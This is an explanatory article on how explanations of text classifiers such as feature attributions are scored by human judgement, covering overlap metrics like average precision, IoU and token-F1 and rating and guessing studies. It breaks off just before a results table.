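# Scoring explanations of text classifiers by human judgement, and how reliable the scores are

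## What is being judged when an explanation of a text classifier is scored?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text a label from a fixed set. It may label a film review positive or negative, file a forum post under a topic, or flag a comment as toxic. Many classifiers are neural networks such as BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to one labelling task at a time. Such a network has millions of weights, and people cannot tell from reading them why a particular text got its label. A post-hoc explanation accounts for that decision after training, without changing the model. For text, it is usually a feature attribution, which gives each word a number for its influence on the prediction. The many methods for computing these numbers often contradict one another, so researchers score the methods, very often by human judgement.

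In *Interpretation Quality Score for Measuring the Quality of Interpretability Methods*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022) ran six attribution methods on a model's negative classification of the one-line film review "a substantial arc of change that doesn't produce any real transformation". The six explanations all differed, even on whether the word "arc" pushed the model towards the positive or the negative label. DeepLIFT and input times gradient gave it a strong push towards positive, and guided backpropagation gave it a strong push towards negative. LIME made it weakly positive, Kernel SHAP made it weakly negative, and integrated gradients gave it no influence. The text and the model were the same each time, so a reader cannot tell from comparing the explanations whether "arc" counted for or against the film.

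Attribution methods disagree on other sentences too. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a BERT prediction for which the token "eastwood" ranks as the most important in the sentence, the least important, or somewhere in between, depending on the method. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reports that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. This disagreement matters most to people who use explanations to find faults. Bastings and colleagues recount that BERT sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews can learn to ignore most of a review once it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". A developer can catch this only with a good attribution method, and it is hard to tell which methods are good.

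### Where the numbers come from

Before a classifier processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The network uses the embeddings to compute a probability for each label. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives an example in which the line "we never feel anything for these characters" gets a probability of 0.95 for its correct label, negative. "Handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" gets only 0.18 for the same label, so the model wrongly classifies it as positive. An attribution method takes one of these outputs, written f(x) for an input x, and returns one number per token, so it explains one label at a time. A heatmap displays the text with each word coloured according to its number.

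Gradient methods measure how fast the output would change if a token's embedding moved very slightly. The simplest, saliency, takes the derivative of f with respect to the embedding and reduces it to one number, usually its length, which discards the sign. Input times gradient multiplies the derivative by the embedding and adds up the products, which preserves the sign. Both methods can give an important word a score near zero because the network's output is nearly flat where its confidence is already high. Integrated gradients was designed to avoid this problem. It starts from a neutral baseline b, such as a row of padding tokens, moves in small steps along a straight line to the real input x, averages the gradient over those steps, and multiplies the average by x − b. If the steps are fine enough, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b). Guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT, two of the six methods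 in the "arc" example, are related to these methods. Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals during the backward pass, and DeepLIFT replaces gradients with differences from a reference input.

Perturbation methods need no access to the model's internals. Occlusion removes a token or replaces it with a blank, then records the drop in the output. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average a token's effect over all combinations of the other tokens. The number of combinations doubles with each added token, so practical versions such as Kernel SHAP estimate the average from a sample.

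Two methods can give the same word scores of opposite sign, even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.5 for an empty text, 0.9 for "good", 0.4 for "not" and 0.1 for "not good". Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, so occlusion scores "good" at −0.3. The Shapley value averages that −0.3 with the +0.4 that "good" adds to an empty text, which gives +0.05.

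Like related methods, LIME explains a complicated model by using a simpler one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many copies of the text with random words missing, run the classifier on each copy, and fit a linear model to the outputs. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original and uses a limited number of words. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. They describe the classifier only near that text, and if its behaviour is far from linear even there, no linear model may fit it well.

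Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the classifier's output, f(x). Each neuron divides its share of f(x) among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, first applied LRP to text, with heatmaps that show support for a label in red and opposition in blue. In a post from a newsgroup about space, LRP treated the word "ride" as strong evidence against the labels other than motorcycles. The squared gradient, used for comparison, cannot be negative, and it coloured the same word a faint red, for support.

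A network produces attention weights while making its prediction. A layer with attention combines information from several tokens, and the weights it gives them look much like importance scores. Madsen and colleagues count attention as part of the model's design and not as a post-hoc method, though researchers often include both in the same comparisons. Researchers disagree about whether the weights explain anything. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often do not correlate with gradient measures of importance, and that very different weights can produce equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, which reviewed the exchange in 2024, found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

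Much of the disagreement is to be expected, because the methods compute different quantities. Sarpong and Commey write that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", since each one requires an assumption about what the absence of a word means, or what to compare the text with, before it can produce a number. Agreement needs the same caution, because two methods can turn out to be the same calculation. Sarpong and Commey point out that in a simple type of network without bias terms, a standard version of LRP reduces to input times gradient. Agreement between those two methods in such a network therefore doesn't corroborate either one.

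Explanation methods can also differ for reasons other than answering different questions. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random strings of twenty full stops and commas with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and no position or symbol deserved credit. On ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, saliency still picked a token at the very start of the string far too often. Integrated gradients picked positions more evenly but favoured full stops over commas. Some of this bias may come from the models, which can retain biases from earlier training, but not all of it can, because the two methods showed different biases when explaining the same models.

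### Plausible and faithful

If explanation methods differ and some of them err, a score should help us choose between them, but first we need to define what makes an explanation good. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often conflated. They are plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction.

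An explanation can describe a classifier correctly and still seem wrong to readers, as an example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. For one post, LIME traced the decision to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have no bearing on religion. A panel of readers would surely reject these words as reasons for calling a post atheist, yet they appear to explain the classifier's decision correctly. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were labelled atheism, so a model that uses only individual words could easily have relied on it. LIME's output is an approximation and isn't proof by itself, but the word counts support it. If another method had highlighted "God" and "faith" in the same post, readers would have found that explanation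 far more sensible, and the fault in the classifier would have stayed hidden.

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is now common. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) states that it studies plausibility and that the two criteria are not interchangeable. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, organises its discussion of evaluation around the same pair. Jacovi and Goldberg found that most older papers did not name the property they were testing, and that the rest used various terms for it: "persuasiveness" for plausibility, and "fidelity", "accountability" or "trustworthiness" for faithfulness.

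### A score with no fixed meaning

"Interpretability score" can refer to any number that rates an explanation method by human judgement, and there is no standard one. Xie and colleagues list several things researchers have meant by interpretability: that a person can reproduce the model's output, or that people find the explanation convincing, understand it or trust it. Their own score is a weighted sum of three terms: overlap with the words people pick out, brevity, and how well people guess the model's output when shown the explanation. The user chooses the weights, so two teams can report the same score but have measured different things.

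The choice of what to judge affects which method ranks first. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a software framework for comparing attribution methods, ran its tests on one collection of film reviews. SHAP did best on plausibility, DeepLIFT on faithfulness, and integrated gradients on the simplicity of its explanations. Any of the three could therefore be called the "most interpretable", depending on which property is meant, though the order may well change on another dataset.

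Scores based on human judgement come in two basic designs. One compares the explanation with a reference that people supplied. The other shows people the explanation and records how they react.

An explanation is normally scored against a human rationale, which is the set of words a person marks as the reason for a label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets that contain such markings. One has sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is contradiction and the annotators marked "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". A method that gives its highest numbers to those words gets a high human agreement score, calculated with one of several formulas for overlap. Once the markings exist, a researcher can score a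 new method on thousands of texts in an afternoon without anyone looking at the explanations.

How much text people mark as a rationale depends heavily on the material. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used film reviews in which the rationale averages about 56 of 835 tokens, and tweets in which it averages 10 of 20. Rationales also vary in completeness. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence for the label, from comprehensive ones, which contain all of it, and they went back to collect comprehensive rationales for some of their datasets. If an annotator stops at the first sentence that supports the label, a method that highlights a later supporting sentence loses credit for a correct answer.

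Atanasova and colleagues use human agreement scores on the assumption that explanations closer to human reasoning will be easier for users to follow. They do not take agreement as proof that the numbers explain the prediction. Their assumption is reasonable, but it is about readers, and comparing an explanation with pre-marked words does not test it.

Asking people to react to an explanation is a more direct test. Researchers may ask them to rate it, to say which of two classifiers they would trust after seeing explanations from both, or to guess what the model predicted. The guessing task measures simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's output from the explanation. Unlike the other two tasks, it is scored against the model's actual output rather than anyone's opinion of the highlighted words. All three tasks need new participants for every new method, and the participants'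 answers reflect more than the attributions. Palikhe and colleagues describe a comparison between LIME and TransSHAP, a version of SHAP adapted to BERT, in which users slightly preferred LIME overall but liked TransSHAP better for features such as the placement of elements on the screen. Such preferences are partly judgements of graphic design. Atanasova and colleagues object more generally that these studies show low agreement between participants and mostly capture what looks reasonable and appealing to them.

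Some studies use both designs. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) measures the overlap between the words its system extracts from a tweet and the words people marked, and separately gives people the extracted words and asks them to assign a label. It treats both as measures of plausibility. The two scores can disagree, as they did for film reviews in the results of Xie and colleagues. Kernel SHAP had the highest overlap with the words people picked out but the lowest score of the six methods for helping people reproduce the model's output. LIME was best at helping people do this and next to last on overlap. The test used only 50 reviews with three annotators each, and the gaps in the scores for helping people reproduce the output were small, so the exact order deserves little weight. Still, the results give no sign that one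 kind of score can replace the other.

Their procedure also blurs the distinction between the two designs. The annotators saw the coloured words first and then said which should lose their colour and which others should be coloured, rather than marking a clean copy of the text. Each explanation may therefore have influenced the reference it was scored against.

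## How is a score computed from the words people mark as important?

A human agreement score compares the words that people marked in a text with the numbers that an attribution method gave to the words in that text. Most of the formulas in use come from ERASER, the collection of datasets with human rationales. DeYoung and colleagues published the formulas with the data as a starting point, without claiming they were the best. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) implemented three of the formulas in EvalxNLP, a toolkit that runs eight attribution methods on film reviews, hate-speech posts and sentence pairs and scores the output. The arithmetic is simple, but a researcher first has to make several choices about both the marked words and the numbers, and these choices affect the score.

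Suppose people read the one-line negative review "acting is amateurish, the cinematography is atrocious" and mark "amateurish" and "atrocious". A method ranks "atrocious" first, "cinematography" second and "amateurish" third, with the other four words below them.

### Preparing the marked words

The marks depend on the annotators' instructions. In e-SNLI, ERASER's dataset of sentence pairs, annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence if it implied the second, and at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other. If the pair was neutral, they could mark words only in the second sentence. A method that highlights the first sentence of a neutral pair therefore scores lower, even if the classifier relied on that sentence. In most of the ERASER datasets, annotators marked whole sentences, so every word in a marked sentence counts as important, even "the"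 and "of". A method that picks out only the most informative words will miss most of the marked words.

When several people mark the same text, the researcher has to merge their marks. In *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022) had ten data scientists mark words in 1,973 film-review sentences, with several people marking each sentence. They built two references from the marks, a union of every word that anyone marked and an intersection of only the words that a sentence's labellers agreed on. Sentences averaged 3.1 marked words in the union and 0.9 in the intersection. In the intersection, 934 sentences had no marked words, so an explanation had nothing to match.

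Majority voting is the usual compromise. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the words that three people marked in a post attacking supporters of immigration. Nine words got at least one vote (the union), six got at least two (the majority), and four got all three (the unanimous reference). An explanation consisting of exactly the six majority words matches the majority reference perfectly, but it misses three words in the union and has two that are not in the unanimous reference. The paper also uses soft rationales, which average the marks across annotators, so a word with two votes out of three counts as 0.67.

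People mark words, but classifiers process tokens, so the marks have to be matched to the tokens. EvalxNLP's *Benchmarking* guide shows that a user of the toolkit enters a rationale as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per token. Its example, "Worst experience I've ever had!!", has five words, but the list has eleven entries. BERT's tokeniser would produce eleven tokens, because it splits "I've" into three, separates the two exclamation marks and adds a marker at each end of the text. If the list is shifted by one position, it marks the wrong tokens from there on, but the software still returns a score.

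### Preparing the method's numbers

Gradient methods produce a list of numbers for each token, one for each entry in its embedding, and the researcher has to reduce the list to a single number. Atanasova and colleagues tested two ways of doing this that were common in earlier work, taking the mean and taking the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares).

The mean and the norm can rank words differently. Suppose "dull" has the list (0.6, −0.6, 0.1) and "plot" has (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The mean ranks "plot" higher (0.10 against 0.03), while the norm ranks "dull" higher (0.85 against 0.17), because large positive and negative entries cancel out in the mean but not in the norm. However, the norm discards the sign. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many entries smooths out the differences between words, and in their tests the norm usually agreed better with human marks.

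If the tokeniser has split a word, the researcher must also decide how to combine the attributions of its pieces. Suppose it splits "amateurish" into "amateur", with an attribution of 0.3, and "ish", with 0.1. "Atrocious" has an attribution of 0.5, "cinematography" has 0.25, and every other word has less than 0.1. The mean of the two pieces is 0.2, which puts "amateurish" in third place, as in the example. Their sum is 0.4, which puts it in second place, ahead of "cinematography", even though the explanation method and its output are the same.

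The researcher also has to choose which label to explain. Atanasova and colleagues explain the gold label, the one the dataset gives as correct. The alternative is to explain the label the classifier predicted. The two labels are the same when the classifier is right, but they differ for "Handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", the negative line that a classifier took for a positive one. An explanation of the label "negative" would probably put "unfulfilling" first and agree with people's marks. An explanation of "positive" would probably put "handsome" first and score badly, though it may describe the decision accurately. Explaining the gold label is fair in one respect, since people marked their reasons for that label, but on misclassified texts the score then rates the explanation of a label the classifier didn't choose.

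### Scoring the whole ranking

Average precision (AP) uses the method's full ranking. Start at the top and go down. At each word that people marked, work out the precision, which is the share of words so far that people marked. Then average these precisions over all the marked words:

AP = (1/m) × Σ P(k) × rel(k)

Here m is the number of marked words, P(k) is the precision over the top k words, and rel(k) is 1 if people marked the word at rank k and 0 if they did not. In the example, "atrocious" is at rank 1, where the precision is 1. "Amateurish" is at rank 3, and two of the top three words are marked, so the precision there is 2/3. The average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Mean average precision (MAP), which Atanasova and colleagues use, is the mean of the average precision over all texts.

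How the researcher treats word pieces can by itself change the score. If the researcher adds together the attributions for the pieces of "amateurish", the two marked words come first and the average precision is 1. If the researcher leaves the pieces separate and counts both as marked, the order is "atrocious", "amateur", "cinematography", "ish", and the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. The same set of attributions can score 0.83, 0.92 or 1.

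A score of 0.83 should also be compared with chance. With two marked words out of seven, a random order gets 0.48 on average, and even the worst possible order gets 0.23. The chance level rises with the share of the text that people marked, so the same score can be far above chance on one dataset and no better than chance on another. DeYoung and colleagues measured the chance level for a closely related score, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), by assigning random scores to tokens. This gave an AUPRC of 0.014 on medical articles several thousand tokens long and 0.594 on commonsense questions of about 28 tokens. On those questions, a gradient method got 0.585 and LIME got 0.544, both slightly worse than random.

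The AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Each point on the curve comes from a threshold, which moves step by step from the highest attribution to the lowest. At each step, precision and recall are calculated for the words above the threshold, where recall is the share of all marked words that they include. Average precision is one way to calculate the area. It adds up rectangles between the points. The earlier toolkit ferret joins the points with straight lines instead, which gives 0.79 rather than 0.83 on the example.

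Though small, the difference can reverse the order of two explanations. Suppose another method gives "atrocious" a positive number and every other word exactly zero, so that it misses "amateurish". The six tied words all pass the threshold together, and precision falls from 1 to 2/7 as recall rises from 1/2 to 1. Average precision is then 0.64, below the 0.83 of the method that ranked "amateurish" third, but the area computed with straight lines is 0.82, above that method's 0.79. Such ties are common. LIME uses a limited number of words and gives the rest no weight, and ferret has an option that sets all negative attributions to zero.

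Two papers can also use the same name for different formulas. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) reports a "mean average precision" for which people rank the important words as well as choosing them. A word counts only if the method gives it the same rank as people did. In the paper's example, people rank five words of a film review in this order: "fantastic", "fascinating", "absolutely", "delightful", "movie". The method chooses the same five words but swaps the last two, so three ranks match and the score is 0.6. Ordinary average precision would be 1, because people chose all five words. If the method put "movie" first and kept the other four in the human order, no ranks would match and the score would be 0.

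Mersha and colleagues defend the strict rule by pointing to fields such as medicine and aerospace, where misreading a prediction can have severe consequences. Unlike labels of zero or one, their rankings show which words people found most important. But a one-place shift seems a poor reason to give an explanation a score of zero, and their highest result, 0.97 for LIME on a large model, isn't comparable with MAP in the usual sense.

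### Keeping only the top words

Other metrics compare two sets of words, so the researcher keeps only the method's top K words. Precision is the share of the kept words that people marked, and recall is the share of the marked words that the method kept. Token-F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard overlap, is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

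The table shows the example with different cut-offs, taking "acting" as the fourth word in the ranking.

| Words kept | Precision | Recall | Token-F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| atrocious | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 1/2 |
| atrocious, cinematography | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1/3 |
| atrocious, cinematography, amateurish | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 | 2/3 |
| atrocious, cinematography, amateurish, acting | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1/2 |

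The ranking is the same in every row, yet token-F1 falls, rises and falls again as K grows. For a single text, token-F1 always equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so reporting IoU as well adds no information. The two measures can give different results when a researcher averages over texts or sets a pass mark.

A common pass mark is an IoU of 0.5. In EvalxNLP's *Evaluation Metrics*, IOU-F1 is the share of texts on which the explanation reaches that mark. If the researcher keeps two words of the example, the IoU is 1/3 and the explanation fails. If the researcher keeps three, the IoU is 2/3 and the same explanation passes. Keeping one word or four gives an IoU of exactly 1/2, which passes in EvalxNLP but fails under ERASER's rule, which requires more than 0.5. Rationales are often short, so IoUs of exactly 0.5 will come up often.

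Averages of these scores can hide different patterns of error. Suppose one method has an IoU of 1/3 on each of two texts, and another matches one text perfectly and misses the other completely. Both have an average token-F1 of 0.5, so they look equal on that score alone. The first method has an average IoU of 0.33, and the second has 0.5. The first method's share of passes is 0, compared with 0.5 for the second, so someone who reads only IOU-F1 would think that the first never works, even though it partly matches both texts.

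The score also depends on how it is averaged across texts. A macro average is the mean of each text's token-F1, while a micro average pools the word counts of all texts and calculates a single F1. For example, a method might select exactly the two marked words in a tweet, then select fifty words in a long review and find only ten of its fifty marked words. The macro average is 0.60, but the micro average is 0.23 because the review supplies nearly all of the words. The ferret code can return either and defaults to macro, and EvalxNLP reports the macro average.

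Researchers usually set K once for a whole dataset. In EvalxNLP it is the average length of the human rationales, and the toolkit keeps only words with positive attributions. DeYoung and colleagues had used the same average to decide how many words to remove when testing faithfulness. HateXplain is a set of about 20,000 social media posts with marked words. The rule for it is to keep the top five words, which is close to the average length of the marks, according to haspi's *External benchmarks*, the documentation of a project that includes hate-speech detection.

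When K is fixed, even a perfect ranking fails on some texts. For example, if the software always keeps five words and a pass requires an IoU above 0.5, no method can pass on a post where people marked fewer than three words or more than nine. With two marked words, the best possible IoU is 2/5, and with ten it is 5/10. These posts still count as the method's failures in the average. A researcher could avoid this by setting K for each text to the number of words people marked, but the method would then get information from the reference.

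### Matching spans

ERASER's original rule for IoU differs from the one in the toolkits. DeYoung and colleagues wanted to give credit for partial matches, because one extra token prevents an exact match but usually doesn't change the meaning. They borrowed IoU from computer vision, where researchers use it to compare the boxes that people and programs draw around objects, and applied it to spans, which are stretches of neighbouring words. A predicted span counts as a match if its IoU with any marked span is above 0.5. These matches give a precision, a recall and an F1, as matching words do.

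In the example, "amateurish" and "atrocious" are separate one-word spans. If the method keeps two words, one of its two spans matches one of the two marked spans, so the span F1 is 0.5. If it keeps three words, two of its three spans match the two marked spans, so the span F1 is 0.8. Because the pass mark applies to each span rather than to the whole text, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

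The toolkits treat all the kept words in a text as a single set, wherever they appear. EvalxNLP's documentation describes a span-level score, but the formula takes one IoU per text. A comment in the ferret code quotes ERASER's definition for two spans, but the code calculates the IoU of the two word sets, with no pass mark. The explanation with two kept words would score 0.5 under ERASER's rule, 0 in EvalxNLP and 0.33 in ferret. The one with three kept words would score 0.8, 1 and 0.67, respectively. As haspi's documentation explains, ERASER's F1 reduces to the share of texts that pass if each text has just one rationale. That condition holds when the software treats all the marked words in a text as one rationale, even if they are scattered.

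Matching by spans gives much lower scores to scattered highlights. Suppose people marked the phrase "the cinematography is atrocious", and a method kept only "cinematography" and "atrocious". Token-F1 would be 0.67 and the IoU of the word sets would be 0.5. But each kept word is a separate span that covers a quarter of the marked phrase, so neither would match and the span F1 would be 0.

ERASER's results show a similar pattern. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that selects words from a film review and classifies the review from those words alone. They trained one version on human rationales and another only on the labels. The version trained on rationales had a better span score (0.124 against 0.012) but a worse token-F1 (0.285 against 0.322). The label-only version would score this way if it picked isolated words within longer marked phrases. DeYoung and colleagues used span scores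 only for models that select pieces of text. For methods that give every token a number, such as LIME and gradients, they measured agreement with AUPRC. The toolkits extended IoU to those methods, which made the scores depend on a cut-off.

Scores with a cut-off and scores without one can rank two versions of a classifier in opposite orders. Muscato and colleagues found this on HateXplain, where they trained BERT classifiers with the help of human marks and used the attention weights as explanations. A version trained on the majority's marks scored 0.141 on IOU-F1, which uses a cut-off, and 0.745 on AUPRC, which does not. A version trained on the union of the marks scored 0.495 on IOU-F1 and 0.239 on AUPRC. They used a single random seed, so the exact gaps may not hold up, but both are large.

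### Information that the metrics leave out

None of these formulas measures whether an attribution has the right sign. Suppose a method wrongly treats "atrocious" as strong evidence that the review is positive. If the researcher ranks words by the size of their attributions, "atrocious" still comes first and the average precision is still 0.83. Ranking by signed values avoids this, but then correct negative attributions don't raise the score. In "Handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", for example, a method might correctly count "handsome" as evidence against the label "negative". People who mark reasons for that label would leave "handsome" unmarked, and the toolkits can drop negative attributions before calculating any scores.

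Most of the metrics also ignore how much more important one word is than another. Attributions of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2 for the top three words produce the same ranking as 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005, and therefore the same score, though the heatmaps would look very different. The human marks are just as coarse, since a word that decides the label and a word that barely helps both count as 1.

El Zini and colleagues tried to account for the sizes of the attributions by using them to weight precision and recall. Their weighted precision divides the total attribution of the correct words by the total attribution of all the words in the explanation. With 0.5 for "atrocious", 0.25 for "cinematography" and 0.2 for "amateurish", it is 0.7/0.95 = 0.74, compared with 0.67 without weights. Their weighted recall divides the total attribution of the correct words by the number of marked words, which gives 0.7/2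 = 0.35. If a method doubled all its attributions, the ranking and the heatmap would stay the same, but the weighted recall would rise to 0.70. Weighted recall can therefore compare methods fairly only if their attributions are on the same scale.

Synonyms get no credit either. If a review calls a film "atrocious" in one sentence and "dreadful" in another, and only "atrocious" is marked, a method that highlights "dreadful" scores as badly as one that highlights "the", even though it has found an equally good reason. Muscato and colleagues list this failure to recognise equivalent meanings among the drawbacks of token-F1 and IOU-F1, along with fixed thresholds and the neglect of graded importance. Some sentences have no word to mark. El Zini and colleagues' labellers marked nothing in "not even the hanson brothers can save it", because a reader needs to know who the Hanson brothers are to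 see why the line is negative.

The metrics also count each word separately, although some words are reasons only in combination. In "none of this is very original, and it isn't particularly funny", the labellers agreed in marking "none", "is", "n't" and "funny". "Funny" supports the label "negative" only because "isn't" comes before it. A method that keeps only "funny" has a precision of 1, the same as a method that keeps only "n't", yet anyone who saw only "funny" highlighted would expect a positive review. To score this case properly, people would have to mark "isn't" and "funny" as a pair, and the method would have to give the pair a separate score.

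## How is a score computed from people's reactions to an explanation?

Overlap formulas do not measure whether an explanation misleads its readers, as the single word "funny" would if it came from a negative review. To measure this, a researcher has to show the explanation to people and record their responses. The participants can rate the explanation on a scale or use it to guess something about the classifier. Some researchers combine these responses with overlap in a single number.

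### Ratings

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) used ratings to test explanations from a modified BERT. They changed its layers so that, for any text, the whole computation reduces to multiplying the input by a single matrix. The attributions come directly from that multiplication. For comparison, they applied three post-hoc methods to an ordinary BERT.

Five master's and doctoral students rated the explanations of 50 short texts. Half were social media posts that the models had labelled toxic or not toxic, and half were news items sorted by topic. Each text came with the predicted label and four heatmaps in random order. The students judged how well each heatmap supported the prediction, even if the prediction was wrong. They used two scales from 1 to 5. The lowest, middle and highest grades on each scale mean roughly the following.

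| Rating | "Human interpretability" | "Human agreement" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unclear or noisy, offers no insight | Contradicts human reasoning or lacks logic |
| 3 | Useful, but cluttered with irrelevant details | Matches human reasoning in part |
| 5 | Highlights only the most relevant words | Matches human reasoning fully |

The score on each scale is the average rating. The B-cos explanations scored highest on both scales, and the differences remained significant after a correction for six comparisons. But the students rated explanations of two different models, so the ratings can't show whether the redesigned BERT scored higher because its explanations are clearer or because it bases its predictions on words that people find sensible.

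It is also doubtful that the two scales measure different things. Wang and colleagues intended them to, noting that an explanation can be easy to follow without resembling human reasoning. For the classifier that recognised atheism by the header words "Posting" and "Host", a heatmap highlighting only those two words makes the model's reasoning clear, so it deserves a 5 for interpretability and a 1 for agreement. But the instructions reserve a 5 on the interpretability scale for heatmaps that highlight only relevant words. Raters cannot look inside the model, so they can judge only whether a word is relevant to the topic, and many would probably mark this heatmap down on both scales.

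Readers notice a cluttered heatmap at once, so their ratings reflect clutter, which a ranking measure such as average precision ignores. But a tidy heatmap can look better than it is. The B-cos model has a setting, B, that controls how closely its weights must line up with the input, and a higher B leaves fewer words noticeably coloured. At B = 1.5, which Wang and colleagues used in the rating study, masking the words that the explanation ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 60 points on average. At B = 2.5, the average drop was only 27 points, so the sparser heatmaps were a worse guide to what the model used, at least by this test. Raters might well have preferred them, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

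The result also depends on which quality people rate. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared local explanations, which account for one prediction, with global ones, which describe the classifier as a whole. People found the global explanations more satisfying and trustworthy but less practical, a difference that an average over all three qualities would hide.

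### Guessing the classifier's output

Unlike a rating, a guess about what the classifier did can be marked right or wrong. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, showed crowd workers whole texts with 10 or 20 words highlighted and asked which label the classifier had chosen, whether or not that label was correct. The score is the share of correct guesses, which directly measures simulatability. The classifier was a small neural network of a kind that BERT soon replaced. It sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. Five workers answered each question, giving 15,300 answers in total.

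| Source of the highlighted words | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52% | 62% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 80% | 74% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 85% | 76% |
| Occlusion | 87% | 74% |
| Saliency | 85% | 79% |

Every method scored higher than random words, and LIME improved when it used more altered copies of the text. The better methods scored close together, and their order differed between the two datasets.

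Because the workers could also read the text, correctly classified texts are a poor test of an explanation. Someone who ignores the highlights and decides for themselves whether a review is positive will usually match a classifier that got it right. On one class of correctly classified newsgroup posts, workers who saw ten random words highlighted guessed the classifier's output 66% of the time, slightly more often than those who saw words chosen by occlusion (65%). Misclassified texts are a better test. When the classifier had labelled a positive review negative, workers with ten random words guessed its output only 36% of the time, because they were reading the review and answering "positive". Workers with ten words chosen by saliency guessed it 73% of the time. Nguyen deliberately included many misclassified texts. A random sample of an accurate classifier's output would contain few of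 them, and the methods' scores would be closer together.

Nguyen also checked whether the score falls when the explanations get worse. Nguyen took saliency's top ten words for the film reviews and replaced two, four, six and then eight of them with random words. On correctly classified positive reviews, accuracy fell step by step from 94% to 74%. The score therefore responds to quality, though it is still fairly high when eight of the ten words are random.

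The workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On film reviews, saliency raised accuracy by 33 percentage points over random words, but it raised average confidence only from 3.4 to 3.7. A researcher who had collected only confidence ratings would have seen little difference between the two kinds of explanation.

People can guess wrong even when an explanation is accurate. In one case, the classifier confidently labelled a post from the atheism newsgroup as Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "seminary", "question" and "proofs", which are all more frequent in the Christianity newsgroup. The explanation was probably accurate, but most of these words give no clue to someone who doesn't know the word counts, and the workers guessed atheism. A guessing score measures how much a particular audience learns from an explanation, which may be very little when the classifier's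 decision is strange, even if the explanation is accurate.

Nguyen compared the workers' success at guessing with an automatic measure, the average drop in the classifier's probability as the top ten words are removed one by one. The correlation never exceeded 0.37, and it was slightly negative for some newsgroup posts. Workers also guessed better when the classifier was more confident, so part of any guessing score reflects how easy the texts are.

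### Different guesses, different winners

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, gave people three tasks, each matching a different use of an explanation. In every task, a correct answer gives the explanation method 1 point if the person is confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer gives it −1 or −0.5. The method's score is the average of these points, which falls between −1 and 1.

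In the first task, people try to spot the worse of two classifiers that gave the same text the same label. They see the top fragments of text behind each decision and say which classifier is more reasonable. In the second task, people see only the top three fragments and guess which label a confident classifier chose. The third task uses texts on which the classifier was unsure. People see its predicted label, its probabilities, three fragments for that label and three against, and then guess the true label without seeing the full text. In the first two tasks, people can say they have no preference, which scores 0.

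The classifiers were convolutional networks, which detect short phrases that indicate a text's class. They labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative and scientific abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. Three crowd workers answered each question about the reviews, and one university student answered each question about the abstracts. The table gives the scores for reviews and then for abstracts. Grad-CAM-Text is a gradient method that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni adapted from image recognition.

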